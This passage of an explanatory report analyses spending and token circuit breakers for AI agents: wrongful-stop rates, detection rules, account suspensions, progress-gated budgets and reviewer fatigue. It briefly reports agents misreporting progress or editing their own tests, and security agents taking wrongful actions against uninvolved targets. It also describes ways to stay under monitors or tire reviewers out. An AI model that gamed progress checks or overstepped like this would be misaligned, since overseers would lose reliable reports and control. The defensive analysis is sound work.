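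The same figures are evidence against a single limit for everyone. A limit of five times the October median would be $12,000 a day. The 90th percentile was nearly double that, so the limit would have stopped more than a tenth of the researchers.

### Why most stops can be wrongful

If a company has 500 agents and its gateway checks each one hourly, the gateway makes 12,000 checks a day. An error rate of 0.1 percent on healthy agents would then cause 12 wrongful stops a day. If one agent a day really does run away and the gateway always catches it, 12 of the day's 13 stops are wrongful even with that low error rate.

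This happens because healthy hours vastly outnumber runaway ones. With N agents, c checks a day, a false-trigger rate f, and R runaways a day of which the gateway catches a fraction d, the wrongful share of all stops is about

Ncf/(Ncf + Rd)

Better detection hardly helps here, since d is already 1. The share falls only if f does.

| False triggers per check | Wrongful stops a day | Wrongful share of all stops |
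|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.001% | 0.12 | 11% |

One runaway a day among 500 agents is probably a lot. If the company had one a month, 360 of 361 stops would be wrongful at the 0.1 percent rate. Reviewers would learn to expect each stop to be a mistake and might reset the real runaway along with the rest.

At the same error rate, a single agent would be wrongly halted only about once every six weeks, so its operator would hardly notice.

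A breaker whose stops are mostly wrongful can still save money if the runaway it prevents would have cost more than the 12 wrongful stops together. If it prevents a loss like the $50,000 in Mandiant's case, each wrongful stop could cost up to about $4,200. If it prevents a loss like the $235 that a Claude Code user lost, the limit is only about $20 per stop, or a few minutes of an engineer's time.

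If each of the 12 agents wrongly stopped in a day waits eight hours for a person to respond, the company loses 96 of its 12,000 daily agent-hours, or 0.8 percent. That is a small share for the company, but anyone who needs one of those agents that day has to do without it for a whole shift.

Twelve a day is an average, and wrongful stops tend to come in clusters. If month-end work caused all 360 of a month's wrongful stops, the company would have none for 29 days and then lose up to 360 of its 500 agents on the last day. Clustering also means that wrongful stops don't rise in proportion to how often the gateway checks. Checking every minute makes 720,000 checks a day, but sixty triggers during one agent's busy hour count as one stop.

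### Splunk's two-deviation rule

Splunk's published detection rule *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens* has a much higher false-trigger rate than any in the table. Splunk sells software for searching security logs, and the rule is for companies that use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. For each identity, the rule calculates the mean and standard deviation of tokens per response. It flags the identity if its largest response is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

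An ordinary response rarely does this. If response lengths follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of them lie that far above the mean. But the rule tests the largest response, so an identity escapes only if all its responses stay below the line. For an identity with 100 calls, the chance of being flagged is about

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If each of the company's 500 agents made 100 calls an hour, the rule would flag about 450 of them every hour. To cut the rate to 0.1 percent, the operator would need a threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a higher one for real response lengths with a heavy tail.

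The size of the excess doesn't matter either. Suppose the invoice agent writes 79 responses of 250 tokens and one of 251. The standard deviation is then about 0.11 tokens and the threshold is 250.24, so the rule flags the agent for one extra token.

The rule can also miss a runaway. In the loop over the unreadable scan, every response has 250 tokens, so the largest equals the mean and the rule never fires, however many calls the agent makes. It also can't fire with five calls or fewer, because no response can then lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, by the limit that Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe.

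By default, Splunk's rule runs every hour on the 60 minutes of calls that ended ten minutes earlier. Unless the operator lengthens that period, the rule compares the largest response only with others from the same hour, so a model that has written long answers all hour looks normal. This is a weaker comparison than the phrase "historical baseline" in Splunk's description suggests.

The rule can still be useful because Splunk doesn't use it to stop anything. It is off by default, and once an operator turns it on, a match creates only a risk event, a record with a score of 20 that doesn't raise a full finding for analysts by itself. Splunk also warns that the rule may flag identities with few calls, large summarizing jobs and automated pipelines whose output varies. An investigator can combine this weak signal with others. An operator who connected the rule to a command that revokes credentials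 would shut down most of a busy company's agents within an hour.

### Measured rates

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides measured rates of wrongful stops for limits meant to halt an agent.

| Limit | Harmless work | Wrongful stops |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rule, moderate setting | 1,050 short runs | 2 |
| Fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens | The same 1,050 runs | 0 |
| Five tool rounds in a row | 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps | 60 |
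| $0.10 a session | The same 60 workflows | 7 |
| $0.10 a session | 24 other workflows | 9 |

The growth rule, which compares each jump in prompt length with the session's first prompt, fired wrongly on two of the short runs, or 0.19 percent. In both, the first prompt was unusually small, so ordinary growth looked large beside it. The researchers then found a variant that avoids both errors but lets attacks reach 5.05 percent of their full cost before the stop, instead of 4.13 percent. They chose the variant after seeing the two errors, so its avoiding them on the same runs isn't an independent test.

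The fixed ceiling stopped no legitimate work, but it acts later in an attack. An operator who picks it accepts a larger loss from each attack in exchange for fewer interruptions.

Both rates come from too few runs to establish how often legitimate work would be stopped at a large company. Two errors in 1,050 runs are statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7 percent, and zero errors with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If 500 agents each completed one run an hour, the measured 0.19 percent would mean 23 wrongful stops a day, and 0.3 percent would mean 36. The uncertainty is even greater because the runs repeated the same 210 scenarios five times, on four models. The runs were also short, at about three turns each, while the invoice agent makes eight calls per invoice.

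When the researchers ran 20 longer workflows three times each, the cap on tool rounds interrupted every run at the sixth turn. A limit of five rounds in a row always interrupts a task that needs more than five. As people give agents longer tasks, the rate of wrongful stops under such a cap can rise from zero to 100 percent without any change to the limit.

After the researchers relaxed that cap, the spending limit stopped seven of the 60 workflows, typically at turn 13. In a separate test on Mistral Small 4 with only the spending limit active, it cut off nine of 24 workflows, and only 13 succeeded. When allowed to spend more, the median session in that test cost 11.4 cents, so the ten-cent limit was below the normal cost of the work.

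### Accounts cut off by mistake

In the best-documented wrongful cut-offs, providers automatically suspended whole accounts and mostly did not disclose why. None is known to have resulted from a consumption limit, but they show the harm a mistaken stop can cause.

The largest stoppage hit Railway, a company that runs other people's software. It has more than three million users, who host around 10 million services, APIs and databases there (TechRadar, *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*, 2026). On 19 May, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account, along with many other customers' accounts (Khanduri and De Arkland, *Incident Report*, 2026). Railway's staff found the cause at 22:19 and regained access ten minutes later, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

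After access was restored, the disks, computers and network connections each had to recover separately. The disks were all ready by 23:54, but traffic didn't flow again until after 01:30. An operator who measures a wrongful stop only by how long it takes to reverse would have recorded ten minutes here and missed nearly all the damage.

The outage also affected customers whose software didn't run on Google's computers. Railway runs some customers' software on its own machines and on Amazon's, and these machines kept working after the suspension. But the equipment that directs visitors to them got its list of routes from a system hosted at Google. When the stored copies of that list expired, visitors couldn't reach any Railway customer's software in any region.

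During the recovery, a second control blocked legitimate work, this time in response to request volume. The outage had cleared Railway's caches, so its systems sent GitHub far more login and build requests than usual, many of them retries. At 02:47, GitHub began rate-limiting them, which blocked builds and kept some users from logging in. This made the incident last longer for those users.

A wrongly stopped agent can be stopped again when it works through its backlog. If the invoice agent is suspended for six hours, sixty invoices pile up. When it tries to clear them in one hour, it uses six times its baseline, and the breaker trips again.

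Railway's report doesn't estimate the cost of the outage. InfoQ (2026) quotes one customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure because of it, and notes that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

In a smaller case in April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial-technology company, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Employees lost access to workflows and data they needed. Botcrawl's *Claude Suspends 60+ Belo Accounts* reports that the accounts were later restored and the suspension was described as a false positive. Belo apparently got no clear explanation of what it was supposed to have done, so it could not have changed its behavior to avoid another suspension.

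Individual users have posted similar but unconfirmed reports on Google's developer forum. *GCP Account Restricted (False Positive?) after using AI Studio API* describes a user who lost access after about $3 of calls through an agent tool and suspected that simultaneous requests were the cause. *Account disabled for ToS violation* describes a user who asked a model to read about 50 images five times each and was cut off with around 60 percent of the quota unused. If these reports are accurate, staying under the published limits did not protect either user. Google may also have had reasons that the users did not know or mention.

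GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* is a rare published account of wrongful blocking that includes rates. It describes emergency rules against past abuse that engineers had left running. The rules later began to match legitimate visitors, who got "Too Many Requests" errors after "making a handful of normal requests" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

GitHub's figures, as summarized by sysdesign-wiki (2026) and Plushcap, show that a false-trigger rate depends heavily on which requests it is measured against. GitHub's rules combined a technical fingerprint with a check on behavior. Of the requests that matched a suspicious fingerprint, 0.5 to 0.9 percent also matched the behavior check, and GitHub blocked all of those. Wrongful blocks made up only 0.003 to 0.004 percent of all traffic, or about 30 to 40 in every million requests. Such averages don't show how unevenly the blocks fell, because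 a visitor who matched both checks was blocked every time.

### When one fault stops everything

Some legitimate work stops even when a breaker is right to trip. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes this case against ordinary software breakers, which protect a caller from a failing service. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* argues that large systems are built to keep serving most people when part of the system fails, and that a breaker turns this partial failure into a complete one.

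Brooker's example is a database split across three machines by the first letter of each customer's name. If the machine for A to H is overloaded, requests for those customers fail while the rest succeed. A breaker that treats the whole database as down also blocks requests for customers from I to Z, which would have succeeded, while one that treats it as working does nothing for customers from A to H. To avoid both problems, the breaker would have to predict whether each request will succeed, and the calling program usually doesn't have enough information about the database to do that.

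A consumption breaker has the same problem on the caller's side. One unreadable scan causes the invoice agent's loop, but the breaker stops the whole agent, so every other invoice has to wait. If it trips at 14:28 and nobody resets it until 09:00 the next morning, about 185 good invoices are waiting by then. This still counts as a correct stop in the base-rate arithmetic above.

Sharing a breaker makes the problem worse. Suppose ten sub-agents use one credential, each normally consumes 400,000 tokens an hour, and the breaker trips at five times their combined baseline, or 20 million tokens an hour. If one sub-agent gets stuck while the other nine work normally, it has to use 16.4 million tokens in an hour, 41 times its usual amount, before the breaker trips and stops all ten.

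## How can wrongful stops be made rarer and less costly?

A fixed cap stops an agent that has nearly finished as well as one that is stuck. An operator can avoid many wrongful stops by releasing the budget in stages, each after a system outside the agent confirms that the work is advancing. The other remedies have less evidence behind them, and each has a drawback, usually larger losses from runaway agents or a greater need for human attention.

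### Budgets that grow with verified progress

In the test on Mistral Small 4, a 10-cent cap cut off nine of 24 workflows. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same workflows with a cap that rose to 13 cents when the agent reached the seventh of ten milestones, and to 16 cents when it reached the tenth and only had to give its final answer. The program running the agent verified each milestone.

| | Fixed cap | Cap that rises with progress |
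|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Runs stopped before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Runs lost to a tool failure | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per run | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Total cost divided by completed tasks | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

The rising cap cost more per run because it let more runs continue to the end. It was a third cheaper per completed task, since eleven of the runs under the fixed cap cost money without producing a correct answer.

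The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have let just as many tasks finish. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from tying the money to progress and how much from allowing more of it. An advantage of the staged cap is that it still stops an agent at 10 cents if it gets stuck before the seventh milestone.

The fixed cap also did better when it ran second, with 9 of 12 tasks succeeding instead of 4, probably because the provider had cached some of the text by then and charged less for it. With the rising cap, 11 of 12 succeeded whether it ran first or second. A smaller test on another model had no interruptions in 12 workflows, nine of which finished. In a replay of the same runs, a fixed 10-cent cap would have interrupted two.

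For the invoice agent, the gateway could allow 80,000 tokens per invoice and release the next 80,000 when the accounting system shows that the agent has entered the invoice and matched it to an order. All sixty month-end invoices would go through. An agent looping over the unreadable scan would run out of tokens on its 13th call, in under five minutes. It could then set that invoice aside for a person and start the next one. After three failures in a row, the gateway could stop the agent.

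### Why the agent's own report doesn't count

An agent in a runaway loop may report every attempt as progress, and a malicious tool can report to the agent that it has almost finished. Zhang and colleagues therefore ignored progress reports from both the model and its tools. The agent had to reach milestones in order, so it couldn't get more money by repeating one.

Agents are also poor at predicting how much more they will consume. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents at each step to predict a range for their remaining consumption. Even agents trained for this task gave ranges that contained the true figure at most 47 percent of the time.

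Telling an agent its budget doesn't solve the problem either. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on program repair with small open models. In the main comparison, agents with almost no limit fixed 73.5 percent of the programs, and agents under an unannounced cap fixed 53.5 percent. Agents told about the cap fixed 57.9 percent, but agents given an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead fixed 60.7 percent.

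In the same experiment, agents without the cap used about 9,500 more tokens per attempt and fixed one more program in every five attempts, which is roughly 47,000 tokens per extra repair. The cap saved money overall only if a repaired program was worth less than those tokens cost.

Progress is easiest to verify when a separate system records the result, as with invoices. A programming agent's test results are weak evidence if the agent can edit the tests. Research progress is even harder to verify, because an agent may read forty papers, correctly conclude that none answers the question, and reach no milestone. Counting the papers wouldn't help, since an agent stuck in a loop could open forty at random. For such work, a person can approve each further instalment of the budget, or the operator can set a generous fixed budget and accept a larger loss if the agent malfunctions.

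### Depth limits that apply only when the context grows

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the cap of five consecutive tool rounds, which had interrupted all 60 of their longer workflows. The new rule limits a long run only when the text the agent carries forward is also growing. It interrupted none of the 60, and when the spending cap was also turned off, every workflow finished.

The researchers designed the new rule on these same 60 workflows, so the result isn't an independent test. Their limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but this is little evidence that the new depth limit works, because the limits on growth and prompt size acted first every time. A loop that adds almost no text would probably get past the depth limit, so an operator who adopts it also needs a spending cap as a backup.

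### Preparing for busy hours

Before enforcing a new threshold, an operator can run it in observation mode. The gateway records when the rule would have stopped an agent but lets the agent continue, and someone later marks each recorded stop as correct or wrongful. The new rule provides no protection during this period, so an older limit or a fixed ceiling should stay in force.

If a trial runs n independent checks on healthy agents without a trigger, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent therefore takes 30,000 checks without a trigger. With hourly checks, 500 agents would reach that number in two and a half days, while a single agent would need almost three and a half years. The trial should also run through at least one month-end rush, which two and a half days in the middle of a month would miss.

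Even a careful trial doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate in later use. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's security alerts and used three periods to set the detectors' thresholds to allow ten false alarms a day. On seven new periods, the better detectors averaged 8.7 to 11 a day, but each exceeded ten in two to four of those periods.

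Some busy hours can be predicted and declared in advance. tianpan.co's *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans* proposes letting an agent claim capacity before a large job starts, with a separate ceiling for abuse. Having a person or a scheduling program make the claim is safer, because a faulty or hijacked agent could raise its own limit. The finance team might declare sixty invoices for the last afternoon of the month, and the gateway would grant 3 million tokens for that job, a quarter more than it should need. A thief active that afternoon could take the spare tokens, about 600,000, unnoticed. The scheme also depends on somebody remembering to declare the job.

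A temporary burst allowance can cover emergencies, which nobody can declare in advance. The gateway might let each agent use 1 million tokens a week above its throttle, and send an alert when an agent does so. That would cover the hour in which a payment system failed and the invoice agent used 1.4 million tokens. Runaway agents would get the same allowance, so the company also needs a cap on all bursts combined. Without one, 500 agents could use an extra 500 million tokens a week, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $5 per million.

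Throttling an agent before stopping it gives people time to respond. In the invoice agent's bad hour, throttling left 33 minutes between the alert and the trip instead of 11. In Canale's simulation, a security team that reviewed every alert took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack. Canale assumed the reviewers' response times, but with delays like these, a person would typically arrive before the breaker trips only if the agent is throttled. Throttling also delays legitimate work and lets a loop that nobody looks at last longer.

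### Pausing without paying twice

A wrongful stop costs less if the agent can resume where it stopped. The saved state has to include the conversation, the unfinished tasks and the budget already used. It also needs a log of every action that affects the outside world, which the agent's program can keep in three steps:

1. Before acting, it writes down the exact action and a number derived from the task, such as the invoice number plus "payment".
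2. It performs the action and sends that number along with it.
3. It records the result.

If the breaker trips between the second and third steps, the log contains an action with no result. When the program resumes, it checks whether the payment system already has a payment with that number, and pays only if there is none. The number must come from the task, because a new random number generated after the restart would make the second payment look new.

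Messages are harder to resend safely, since many email systems don't reject duplicates. A model that resumes from the conversation alone may also write the same message in different words. The program should save the finished text, search the sent mail before trying again, and leave doubtful cases to a person.

Saved state also goes out of date. While the agent was paused, a colleague may have paid the supplier by hand, so the program has to check the invoice again before it continues. The saved conversation may contain bank details, which need the same protection as the original records. After a long pause, the provider may no longer have the conversation in its cache, so the first new call costs more.

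The backlog also needs a plan, or clearing it will trip the breaker again. If sixty invoices are waiting and ten more arrive each hour, an agent working just under its throttle can process about twenty an hour and catch up in six hours. Declaring the backlog as a job would let the agent catch up sooner.

### Who reviews a stop

Having a person review every stop can prevent mistakes, but each review takes time. In Canale's simulation, people handled 76 reviews a day and contained 32 of 73 attacks. When a model was allowed to isolate suspects and dismiss alerts, people handled six reviews a day and the median response time fell to 8.9 minutes, but this setup contained only 17 attacks. The model took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity.

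Reviewers also become less attentive as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the commands they were asked about. In a study of 1,053 paid testers who were each shown one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving a command isn't the same as resetting a breaker. But a tired reviewer could just as easily reset a breaker without looking.

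*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models reviewers who become unreliable after a certain number of cases. With a capacity of 25 cases, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when reviewers were sent every action, and 42 percent got through when they were sent 64 percent of actions. These figures come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people. The model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by creating many harmless alerts before a harmful one. A thief could do the same to a consumption breaker by repeatedly tripping the breaker with little effort.

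The content of the requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of agents' mishaps with files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. A notice that the invoice agent "exceeded its limit" would be similarly unhelpful. A better notice would give the invoice number and report that the agent had made 84 calls to the model and used 2 million tokens without finishing any work.

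When people keep resetting a breaker, operators shouldn't automatically raise its threshold, because the resets may reflect habit rather than a sign that the stops were wrong. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time.

AI reviewers don't tire, but they can act too readily. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) put four frontier models in charge of responding to simulated intrusions, with tools to isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Each model handled 40 episodes, and the share of episodes with at least one wrong action ranged from 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5 percent for GPT-5.2. Every episode contained a real attack, so these figures don't show how often the models would act on a harmless alert. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat,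 but they often also acted against targets that had no part in the attack.

Barnes's follow-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (jbarnes850, 2026), extended the test to eight models, and some newer ones did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 took a wrong action in 97.5 percent of episodes and Sonnet 4.6 in 92.5 percent. Restraint also had a drawback, since Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them.

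Those models date from February 2026 or earlier. *SecRespond* (2026), a July benchmark, tested 23 models on ten computer systems that attackers had already broken into. No model found and repaired all the damage on any of them. The benchmark didn't measure wrongful actions. In Canale's November study, Gemini 4 cut false alarms by about 90 percent but also dismissed every alert for 12 of 39 detected attacks.

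AI reviewers have done better when judging single commands. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, according to gu-log (2026), a summary of Anthropic's engineering work. The AI approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, but about 2 percent once the researchers set aside a flaw in the test material. A block is also milder than a stop, because Claude Code normally tries another approach and asks the user to take over approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

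Canale got better results by limiting the model's authority. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to people, and Gemini 4 could dismiss others only when it was highly confident. These limits, together with better detection beforehand, left 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the detected attacks in the first three simulated periods and four in the next three. An operator could divide breaker trips similarly, so that an AI reviewer can resume an agent after a small overrun but a person reviews large ones. The reviewer should rely on the gateway's records rather than the agent's explanation, because attackers in Canale's tests got alerts dismissed with plausible cover stories, such as an invented ticket number.

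### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

An operator can compare thresholds by adding up what each is likely to cost in a month:

expected cost = wrongful stops × cost of each + runaway loops × loss before the stop + thefts × loss from each

The figures for the invoice agent below are invented. Tokens cost $5 per million, and a wrongful stop costs $40 in staff time and late work. With the threshold at five times the baseline, the month-end rush causes one wrongful stop a month, and at ten times it causes none. The agent gets stuck in a loop once every two months. Once every two years, a thief who knows the limits stays just below them for three weeks, which is how long the thief who took METR's key remained active. The daily cap is 19.2 million tokens, twice a normal day's use.

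| Breaker trips at | Wrongful stops | Loops | Theft | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | $40 | $5 | $168 | $213 |
| 10 times the baseline | $0 | $10 | $378 | $388 |
| 5 times, with the daily cap | $40 | $5 | $42 | $87 |
| 10 times, with the daily cap | $0 | $10 | $42 | $52 |

Without a daily cap, the lower multiple is cheaper if such a theft happens more than once in twelve years. The cap limits the thief to the same amount under either multiple, so the higher multiple becomes cheaper. The month-end day uses only 11.6 million tokens, well below the cap.

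The same method works for a single trip. If p is the probability that the agent has really run away, L the further loss if it continues, and W the cost of a wrongful stop, stopping it is worthwhile when

p > W/(W + L)

If the loop over the scan keeps running after it passes 2 million tokens, it will use another 6.6 million by the end of the hour, costing $33. With W at $40, the gateway should stop the agent if p is above 55 percent. A high token count with no finished invoices would easily justify an estimate that high.

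An agent that sorts emergency calls for an ambulance service might use the same number of tokens, but wrongly stopping it could delay an ambulance. Any automatic threshold implicitly puts a price on that delay, crude as that is. If the service values the harm from a wrongful stop at $50,000, p has to exceed 99.9 percent. Even one wrongful stop in ten years would cost an average of about $417 a month, more than the most expensive row in the table. A major accident would also increase consumption just when callers most needed the agent.

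The comparison can favour intervention just as strongly. Turan assumes that letting a catastrophic action through is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best policy under that assumption was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that the result depends mainly on this ratio.

Letting the ambulance agent keep running isn't safe either, because an agent stuck in a loop may have stopped sorting calls. The service can reduce the harm from a stop by keeping a standby agent with its own identity and budget. When consumption jumps, the gateway alerts a person, starts the standby, confirms that it is handling calls, and only then stops the first agent. If a bad software update affects both agents, human dispatchers have to take over, so the service needs enough of them on duty.
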